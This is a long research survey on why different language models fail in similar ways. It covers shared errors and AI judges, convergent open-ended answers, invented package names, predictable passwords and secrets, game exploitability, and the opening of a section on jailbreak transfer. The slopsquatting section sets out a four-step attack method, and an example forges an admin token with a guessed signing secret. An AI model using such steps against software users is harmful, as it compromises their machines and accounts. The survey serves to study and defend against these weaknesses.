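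Most of the gain came from using different models, and choosing them from different families added only a little. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different families.

*LLMs as a Jury* gives a simple formula for the errors that a consensus cannot detect. If M models take part, the share of questions on which they all give the same wrong answer is

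s^M × average of (1 − p)^M.

Here s is the chance that a model's wrong answer is the one that other models also tend to give. Suppose four models all fail on the same 30% of questions. All four give the same wrong answer on 1.9% of all questions if s is 0.5, and on 12.3% if s is 0.8. On the other failures they disagree, which is at least a sign to the user that something may be wrong.

Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. The paper attributes the high rate of shared errors on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, which it says forces wrong answers to coincide. But more options should make coincidences rarer, and the rate was much lower on GPQA, which usually has four options. Flawed answer keys like those Bradley found, along with real misconceptions that the models share, more plausibly explain some of these errors.

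A model that judges another model's answers can fail in a similar way, because it tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

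Choosing a judge from another developer does not always reduce shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did. Someone who wants an independent check has to measure how the models' errors differ on the specific task.

### Do models converge when there is no right answer?

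Requests for a slogan or a metaphor have no single correct answer, so researchers can use them to test whether models give similar answers even when the question doesn't require it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They studied more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 of the requests 50 times each at temperature 1.

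For most pairs of models, answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from an average of about eight models.

In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and also examined 2,150 of the original study's answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and weaving in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% of the original ones. They describe this as one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives.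 Of the 12 topics they tested, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

This correction makes the answers look more predictable. Of the new answers that used only one metaphor, 85% used the river, which gives a min-entropy of about 0.23 bits. Two equally common metaphors would give 1 bit.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to Jiang and colleagues' baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about as high as the lowest average similarities between models.

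Some convergence remains after this adjustment. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. The share in the original study was 61%, but those pairs were repeated answers from a single model, so that figure cannot show how much different models converge.

The count of eight models also lacks a baseline. It would be 1 if every model had its own style and about 22 if models were interchangeable. There is no comparison with people, who have described time as a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

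Finally, they dispute the conclusion that greater variety requires changes to training. Rewording the request raised the measured variety, although it did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the wording they criticise, presenting training as one part of the solution.

Similarity in meaning between two models' open-ended answers is also a poor predictor of shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.141 among the pairs of models whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 among the pairs furthest apart. A measure based on patterns in the raw text predicted shared errors better. It estimates how much one model's answer helps to compress another's, after allowing for how often each character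 occurs. By that measure, excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar.

### Is preference tuning the cause?

The most direct test would compare how much the errors of different developers' models overlap before and after preference tuning. The closest evidence is a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues, who found that the tendency for more accurate models to be more similar was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning can include supervised fine-tuning, distillation and preference tuning, so this result does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

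Sharpening could produce such a pattern even if no model's most likely answer changes. In the earlier example, the base model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. If two developers start with models that have these same probabilities, sharpening both models raises their CAPA from 0.04 to 0.93, and they then nearly always give the same wrong answer to the second question. But if one model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the other does the reverse, sharpening lowers their chance of agreeing from 48% to 3%.

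Preference tuning could therefore turn a tendency that models share from pretraining into an error that users see almost every time. This sharpening can't explain the agreement in the Colombian test, where the models answered at a temperature of zero, because it doesn't change which answer is most likely.

Huang and colleagues found many more confident errors after post-training, especially on moderately obscure topics, but they did not measure whether different tuned models gave the same false answers. Preference tuning might also add shared tendencies. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people considered several answers about equally good. If developers' reward models favour the same answers in such cases, training could push their language models towards those answers. Nobody has shown that this happens with factual errors.

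Post-training can also make models less alike. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the preferences of Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B among 15 outcomes, although the two models share the same base weights. Llama's preferences correlated much more strongly with those of models from DeepSeek (0.60) and OpenAI (0.57). The comparison is weak because only 37% of Hermes's answers were usable and its preferences did not closely match those of any other model. It also measured preferences, and errors may not follow the same pattern.

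Other causes are at least as plausible:

- **Shared pretraining data.** Developers train on much of the same public text and can inherit the same misconceptions. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas already resembled those of the models, with a correlation of 0.87. With only five areas, this is suggestive at best.
- **Distillation.** A student model can copy its teacher's errors, and the teacher may belong to another company, as with Olmo 3's Think models. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, does not rule this out.
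- **Rising capability.** Better models stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still miss include more that are misleading or have a wrong answer key. Their remaining errors can then look more alike without any change in how the models were tuned.

A good test would compare models from several developers after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference tuning. At each stage, every model would answer the same factual questions many times in its own words. If preference tuning creates new shared errors, the models' most common wrong answers should match more often after that stage. If it only strengthens tendencies the models already share, those answers should stay the same and appear in more of the samples.

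## Can an attacker profit from software package names that models invent?

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Most Python packages are stored in a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages in one called npm. When a programmer types an install command with a package's name, the installer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name and can immediately run code from it. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist.

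An invented package name can meet all three conditions for an exploitable error, because an attacker can learn the name by questioning the model, publish a package under it, and wait for someone to install the package without checking it. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, that uploads are free, and that neither registry reviews a new user's first upload.

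Slopsquatting means registering malicious software under these invented names. The older trick of typosquatting depends on people mistyping the name of a real package. In slopsquatting the user copies the name correctly, and the mistake is the model's. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and notes which package names in the answers do not exist.
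2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under those names.
3. A programmer later asks a similar question and gets one of the same names.
4. The programmer, or an AI agent that runs commands on the programmer's behalf, installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on that machine.

The attacker needs only the access to the model that any paying customer has. Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in usage fees. Once the attacker has registered an invented name, checking that the package exists no longer protects users.

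### How often does an invented name come back?

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. Those models are long out of date, but the study is still the best evidence on whether models repeat the names they invent.

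The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of these names, 43% came back in all ten reruns and 39% in none. In total, 58% came back more than once, so only about 3% came back exactly once. These figures imply that a single rerun produced the same name between 46% and 57% of the time. An attacker who sees an invented name once can therefore expect roughly half of the people who send that exact prompt to see it too.

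The sample favours names that models give often, because those names were more likely to appear in the first test. Users also see them more often, so the sample still fairly reflects what an attacker would find. A bigger limitation is that the researchers reran identical prompts, while real users word their questions differently.

An invented name is often the model's most likely answer, which is why the model can repeat it every time. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted sampling to the more likely tokens, the share of invented names rose slightly, so chance selection of unlikely tokens does not explain most of these names.

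The study found much less repetition across models. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each appeared in only one model's output, even though several of the 16 models came from the same families. This suggests that an attacker would have to study every model separately, but the attack looks easier in newer data.

### What newer models invent

In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from four developers, which produced 199,840 replies.

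| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share in the last column mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with openly published weights, now performs about as well as the commercial ones. The best result is close to the 3.6% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024. The true rates may be higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

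These figures come from the paper's fourth version, of November 2026, which corrected an overcount in the earlier ones. The largest correction removed many valid Python import names that earlier versions had counted as inventions. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for importing it into a program. For example, people install scikit-learn but import it as sklearn. Churilov also removed packages that already existed when the model named them and names that no registry would accept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these and a few smaller corrections cut the count from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions removed were import names. A name now counts as missing only if two different checks of the live registry both fail to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

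#### Names that several models share

Churilov compared each pair of models' lists by dividing the number of names on both lists by the number on at least one. The mean across pairs was 0.219. Two lists of 600 names with that overlap would share about 216 names, or 36% of each list. The two Claude models overlapped less than most pairs (0.176), and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most (0.342), so a shared developer does not explain the overlap.

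All five models invented 104 of the names. These shared names are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names, but adding up Churilov's counts for each model shows that they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. This makes the 81% from 2024 less reassuring, because a count of distinct names gives a name that appears once the same weight as one that appears fifty times. An attacker would start with the common names, and registering one could reach users of all five models.

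Some of the 104 names are unavailable to an attacker. Four are in a section of npm owned by an organisation, where outsiders cannot publish. PyPI's security staff reported that the registry's rules allowed registration of only 41 names on an earlier version of the list, and Churilov did not update this number after correcting the list. Of the 104 names, 54 differ by one character from a registered package, and these make up 58% of the shared mentions. A typosquatter might have chosen some of them without consulting a model.

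Each name also appears rarely. The average shared name has 26 mentions in nearly 200,000 replies, or at most one reply in about 7,700. A million similar requests would produce it about 130 times, and only some of those users would install it. An attacker would need many names or very many users, but registration is free, so trying many names costs little.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so the replication does not show whether these models repeat a name as persistently as the 2024 models did.

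### When the false name is already in the question

A related weakness appears when the user supplies the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no one could fulfil, such as using a nonexistent package or writing a mathematically impossible algorithm. The researchers made up the package names and put them in the prompts, so the package requests mostly test whether a model notices a false name, not whether it would invent one.

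When asked to use nonexistent npm packages, models wrote code for them in 94% of cases, but they made the equivalent mistake with misspelled names of real packages in only 14%. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages it was asked to use, although it invented under 5% of the packages it named in Churilov's test.

Models also produced ungrounded code more often for requests framed as writing internal documentation (64%) than for those framed as a quick question (44%).

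The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%. These shares depend on the mix of prompts, which ranged from easily spotted typos to convincing fictional packages, and a more uniform set would probably give the prompt a smaller share. Even so, switching to another of these models would protect a user very little. Thirty-three of the 270 prompts led at least 16 of the 17 models to write ungrounded code, and ten of the twelve requests for nonexistent npm packages did the same.

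Larger models did better mainly on other kinds of request. The failure rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest group of models to 32% in the largest, but on nonexistent npm and Rust packages it fell only from 100% to 85%. Each model answered each prompt only once. All the models were open, so closed models may do better.

An attacker can exploit this weakness only if the false name reaches the user first, perhaps through a tutorial, a colleague or another model's answer.

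### Rust: many errors, fewer openings

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) examined invented names for packages in the programming language Rust, which are called crates. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22.2% of their 48,494 references to crates were to crates that do not exist. The rate ranged from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 27% for Claude 4 Opus. Temperature had no statistically significant effect in the four models tested, and neither did model size in the one family with enough versions to test. But in the 2024 study, higher temperatures led to more invented names.

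The Rust rate is much higher than the 4% or 5% for Python and JavaScript, but the errors it counts are less dangerous. In about 45% of them, the code treated a real module, which is a named part of a crate or of Rust's standard library, as a separate crate. Referring to a crate in Rust source code also doesn't download it. The programmer must first list the crate in a separate project file.

Some of the errors may have come from the researchers' software rather than the models. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names are standard Rust types with a stray letter t in front, which looks like a tab character misread as part of the name.

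Models agreed most on the misused modules, which give an attacker the least to gain. The average overlap between two models' lists, on the same measure Churilov used, was 0.44 for these modules and 0.16 for the other invented names. Models can therefore share many errors without sharing a large attack surface.

### Does anyone register the names?

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent the list of names that all five models invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. The list became public by mistake the next day and stayed online until November 7. The other 2,178 invented names were never public, so Churilov could compare the two groups. If a public list attracts attackers, they should have registered more of the published names than of the unpublished ones.

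As far as the data can show, people did not register published names more often than unpublished ones. Within about six months, someone had registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The main comparison matched unpublished names that exactly four models had invented with published names of similar frequency and length. In this comparison, someone had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

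The experiment was small and could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also had little exposure, with 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy. A list that spread through criminal forums might have a different effect.

Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so registration does not prove bad intent. Of the 24 unpublished names, one was used for a package with malware, which npm removed, and one for an empty reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the packages under the other 22. The one published name was used for an empty package.

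Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models still suggest even though the registries once removed malware published under them. Thirteen of these are npm names that the registry now holds with a placeholder, and Socket judged that a name held this way cannot be exploited. The malware also predates the test, and the models may have learned the names from text about the packages. The finding therefore does not show that attackers picked names because models invented them.

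### From harmless tests to reported attacks

In the best-known demonstration, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package on PyPI under a name that models had invented. According to DZone, a site for software developers, the package received over 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. This is strong evidence that people act on such names, but the download count may overstate how many do, because automated systems that copy or scan a registry also download packages.

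*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a case that shows the difference. In January 2026 its author, Eriksen, registered an npm name that seemed to combine the names of two real tools. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for any new package because of mirrors and scanners, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to AI agents trying to run the tool. Nobody was harmed.

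The invented name had spread to 237 code repositories, and Eriksen traced them all back to one. In October 2025, someone had added 47 machine-written instruction files for AI agents to that repository, apparently without review, and others copied them. A model had to invent the name only once for people and agents to spread it by copying, so more varied answers from the model would not have stopped the spread.

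There is less evidence of criminal use. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* summarises Koi Security's investigation of a campaign that began in August 2025. The packages had over 86,000 downloads. The attackers reportedly relied on slopsquatting, and an account on libretechni.ca also says they used nonexistent names generated by language models. This is the clearest reported case of criminals using the method at scale, but the download total does not measure how many victims had followed a model's suggestion.

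A larger campaign in August 2026 is less clearly slopsquatting. Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quotes one of the organisation's researchers making the same hedged claim. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* reports that the attacker seemed to create packages automatically by combining a few set terms with other words. That method would produce hundreds of names without querying a model, and there is no public evidence that models suggest these names.

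*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes a near miss with slopsquatting. A coding agent recommended an invented package to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, and an attacker had already registered the name with malicious code. The engineer checked the source manually, as company rules required, saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. This single account is second-hand but plausible.

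Agents that install software themselves could make such attacks more profitable, because they may remove the last human check. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers ran their own code through AI assistants by using names the assistants invented. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine platforms were vulnerable. This was only a demonstration, and the invented names were for code repositories, not packages.

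An unclaimed package name can mislead a coding agent even if no model invented it. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a test in which researchers registered an unclaimed package name that appeared in company documentation. Within an hour, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company had contacted their server.

Slopsquatting therefore works, but it has few documented victims. Some invented names recur, several models share the most common ones, and people and agents do try to install them. Attackers have probably used this method, but confirmed cases may be scarce partly because typosquatting and automatically generated names already give attackers easy alternatives.

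### Is preference tuning to blame for the invented names?

None of these studies compares a model before and after preference tuning. Churilov suggests two other reasons why different models invent the same names. Tutorials and documentation often refer to a package by an informal name or the name of one of its modules, and model developers collect much of the same public text for training. Models may also overextend naming conventions, producing the name a package would have if it followed the convention.

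Both explanations fit the evidence. The name Eriksen registered looks like an overextended convention, and the Rust results show that models share a confusion between modules and packages. But Churilov had no access to the training data and could not tell the two explanations apart. Spracklen and colleagues also leave the underlying cause open.

Preference tuning could still make the problem worse, because sharpening could make a model invent the same name every time instead of occasionally. That would help explain why 43% of the invented names in the 2024 study reappeared ten times out of ten. Pretraining alone could also produce that figure if it had already put most of the model's probability on the false names. Counting repeated names at each published training stage of a model such as Olmo 3 would distinguish these explanations.

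Churilov suggests that developers' post-training methods have become more alike, which may have helped bring the models' rates closer together. This is a guess, since the study did not vary the methods. But Churilov also argues that, because the shared names have common origins, post-training by a single developer does not remove them.

Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on answers from which they had removed the invented packages, and its rate of invented package names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%. The model also became much worse at programming, with its score on the HumanEval coding test falling from 51.4% to 25.3%. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence about preference tuning, but it shows that post-training can make invented names much rarer in at least one model, even if those names originate in pretraining data.

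## What happens when a model is asked for something random?

When a model generates passwords, a narrow distribution is itself the error, because a password is weak if the method that produced it is likely to produce it again. No password is wrong in itself, since a perfect random generator could produce any string of characters. An invented package name differs because it is wrong even if a model produces it only once.

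### Fifty requests for a password

The best-known test appears in *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026 by the security company Irregular. Irregular asked each model "Please generate a password" 50 times, in a new conversation each time and at a temperature of 0.7.

Only 30 of Claude Opus 4.6's 50 passwords were distinct. It gave one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, 18 times, and 26 of the 50 began with the same eight characters. GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords in one reply. Counting only the first in each reply, 49 of its 50 were distinct, but 21 began with `vQ7!mZ`. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password, though 41 of its 50 began with `K` or `k`.

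GitGuardian, another security company, followed up by collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, while the GPT-5 models never repeated one. Llama 3.3 70B put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords.

Claude also repeated itself in the second test, but it favoured different passwords. In GitGuardian's sample, every password from Claude Opus began with a lowercase letter, whereas 30 of Irregular's 50 began with a capital. An attacker may therefore have to match the victim's prompt and settings fairly closely.

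### How easy are they to guess?

A truly random character from a set of 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy (log₂ 70), so 16 characters have 98 bits and 20 have a little over 120. Irregular estimated about 27 bits for Claude's passwords and 20 bits for a 20-character password from GPT-5.2, using a different method for each.

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords at 27 bits by counting how often each character appeared at each position, computing the Shannon entropy of each position and adding the results. The first character, for example, was a G 52% of the time and contributed 2.08 bits. Adding the entropies is correct only if the characters are independent, and Claude's clearly are not, so 27 bits is probably too high. Treating each whole password as a single outcome gives 4.0 bits, which is probably too low because the entropy measured from 50 passwords cannot exceed log₂ 50, or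 5.6 bits.

OpenAI's interface shows the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Irregular treated all remaining tokens as a sixth option, computed the entropy at each step of one password and added the results. This grouping makes the estimate too low, and another password's steps might have had higher entropy.

Irregular equates 20 bits with about a million guesses, which would be right if the passwords were about equally likely. This number matters mainly to an attacker who can test guesses without limit, for instance against a stolen file of scrambled passwords. A website that locks an account after five failures would prevent an attacker from making a million guesses.

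It would not stop an attack on the passwords in Claude's sample. Guessing the most common password succeeds 36% of the time, which is a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits, and the four most common passwords cover 48% of the sample. With only 50 draws, the 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure runs from about 24% to 50%, or from 2.1 bits down to 1.0. The sample is large enough to show that one password was very common, but too small to list the rest. Since 26 of the 50 passwords appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next password is new is 26/50, or 52%.

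Raising the temperature reduced repetition but did not eliminate it. At zero, Claude gave its most common password in all ten runs. At 1.0, the highest setting Anthropic allowed, it gave that password in two of ten. Irregular found no significant change between 0.7 and 1.0, but ten runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 36%.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports gaps of 14 or more between logits when GPT-4o was asked to choose between options with stated probabilities. A 70–30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A temperature of t divides the gap by t, so reducing 14 to 0.85 takes a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

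### Secrets written by coding agents

A coding agent can easily avoid the problem by running a command such as `openssl rand`, which draws on a cryptographic random generator. Irregular found that Claude Code usually did this with Opus 4.6 but usually wrote the password itself with the earlier Opus 4.5. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sometimes ran a generator.

Small changes in wording affected the choice. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini-CLI usually used a generator when asked to "generate" a password, but could write one themselves when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents often created a properly random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could write one themselves when the request left out that word. Irregular gives examples instead of rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. Developers may not know that a task involved a password. Schneier on Security's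 *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) also points out that agents working on their own will be creating accounts.

Irregular searched GitHub for typical fragments of model-written passwords and found dozens of matches. GitGuardian trained simple statistical models on its 8,000 samples and used them to classify 34 million passwords that had appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It labelled about 28,000 of them, or 0.08%, as written by language models. GitGuardian reports no false-positive rate, and a rate of one in a thousand would produce 34,000 false matches, more than the number it labelled. Some cases are surely real, since 41 of the commits containing Claude-like passwords named Claude as a co-author. GitGuardian concludes that the problem is not widespread.

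Models also reuse secrets that don't look random. The web security company Invicti generated 20,656 applications with many models, prompts and temperatures for *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025). The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 (5.7%) of them, and several models used it.

Many applications use such a secret to sign login tokens, which record who a user is and what that user may do. In an online ordering application written by GPT-5, the signing secret was "supersecretjwt", the one the model produced most often. The researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in the token to administrator, signed the altered token with the guessed secret and gained access to the administrator's dashboard. Anyone can collect a model's most common secrets in advance by asking it to write many applications. The attack fails if the developer replaces the secret before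 putting the application online.

### Why a predictable player loses

Some games also punish predictability. In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose a player chooses rock with probability r, paper with p and scissors with s. An opponent who knows these probabilities can expect to earn

- r − s by playing paper,
- p − r by playing scissors,
- s − p by playing rock.

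The three amounts add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Any other odds therefore give the opponent a profitable move. If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.3 per round.

A model can choose each option equally often and still be predictable if its choices follow a pattern. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) examines matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Three larger models chose each option about half the time, but they did so by alternating often, which an opponent can anticipate.

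Current models still have this weakness. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The second player earns two units when the choices differ and one when they match. The first player should therefore choose each option half the time, even if matching on one option pays the first player much more. This holds the second player to an average of 1.5 units.

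When that prize was eight times the base amount, all six models chose the high-prize option in 95% to 99.7% of replies after reasoning about the game. Against a player who makes that choice 95% of the time, always choosing the other option earns 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1, or 1.95 units, which is 30% more than 1.5. Many of the replies Foster read contained the correct odds, followed by an argument for a single choice. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people made the same choice, so this bias is not unique to language models.

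Foster also offered the models a tool that returns random numbers. Haiku and Luna used it in most decisions, and an opponent could no longer make a detectable profit from them. The other four models remained exploitable, and the opponent's average gains against them ranged from about 4% to 14%. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced but only 7% when one prize was larger.

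Models can be good at exploiting others and still be exploitable themselves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. The strongest models won more often than people did, but all the programs had patterns that a careful opponent could learn.

### Is preference tuning to blame?

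Irregular, GitGuardian and Invicti tested only finished assistants, so their results cannot show which training stage made the passwords and secrets predictable. Irregular blames next-token prediction itself, and Invicti blames hard-coded secrets in the training data. But tests with numbers and games include base models, which are clearly less predictable than the assistants.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly evenly spread, while the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread by a standard statistical measure. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's chat version answered 7 most of the time. But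 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning appears to have strengthened an existing bias.

The numbers were more evenly spread when ten were given in one reply, but the tuned models most often produced lists with no repeats. A random list of ten numbers from these eleven has no repeats only about 0.15% of the time.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided sampling error by computing the probability of each number directly. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one was further from equal odds. For one small Gemma model choosing between 1 and 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the odds equal rose from 13.5% to 96.6%, and the tuned version gave 17 practically every time. Other models had different favourites. When the range went beyond 10, no number was the top choice in more than 42% of the tuned cases, so an attacker could not simply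 assume that one model's favourite would be another's. Language can also matter within a single model. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.5's numbers were nearly uniform in English but completely collapsed in Chinese.

#### Results by training stage

West and Potts also had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that saw the model's probabilities before every move and countered the most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program chose one to search. The table shows the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

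| Llama 3.1 version | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Equal odds | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

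The base models did best in every column but were still exploitable. DPO caused the largest drop in rock-paper-scissors, and SFT caused the largest in hide and seek. A real opponent would do worse than this program because it would have to estimate the model's probabilities from past moves or from its own copy of the model.

Jang and colleagues found a similar division in OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. They asked for answers with stated probabilities and measured how much probability the model misplaced. The error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DPO therefore accounts for 44% of the increase and SFT for 41%.

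The effect does not require preference tuning, however. Jang and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose chat version had supposedly gone through SFT without RLHF. The chat version's error was about 0.25 higher than the base model's, a larger gap than in Llama 3.1, whose post-training included RLHF. Further pretraining on code did not increase the error in Qwen2.5, so additional training alone does not explain the effect.

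Reasoning can make a model's choices less varied without any change in its weights. When Foster asked Qwen3.8 to choose between two options with stated probabilities, its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points if it reasoned first. In both this test and Yang and Zhang's *Failure to Mix* (2025), models reasoned correctly and then chose the likelier option. When Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time.

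#### What raters reward in a poem

West and Potts's poetry contests suggest one way preferences could favour predictable writing. People compared four-line poems from the 70B base model and two tuned versions on four topics. A base-model poem won for originality every time, and a tuned model's poem won for pleasantness every time. Across the poems, raters' overall preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. Four contests are weak evidence, but training on such judgements would do little to reward originality.

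## Can one attack work against many models?

One attack sometimes works against models from several developers, but it usually fails against some of them. Training different models on the same teacher model's answers appears to make shared attacks easier to find. There is much less evidence that preference tuning does this, and in one comparison the preference-tuned models were the hardest to attack.

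The invented package names and predictable passwords came from ordinary requests. In this section, the attacker also chooses the input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. An attack transfers when an input made to break one model also works on a different model, and models that are vulnerable to the same inputs have a shared attack surface.

### The monoculture argument

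In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with a single crop, so one disease can destroy it. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied the idea to Microsoft Windows, which then had about 94% of the American consumer market. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, spread quickly because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer writes that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997.

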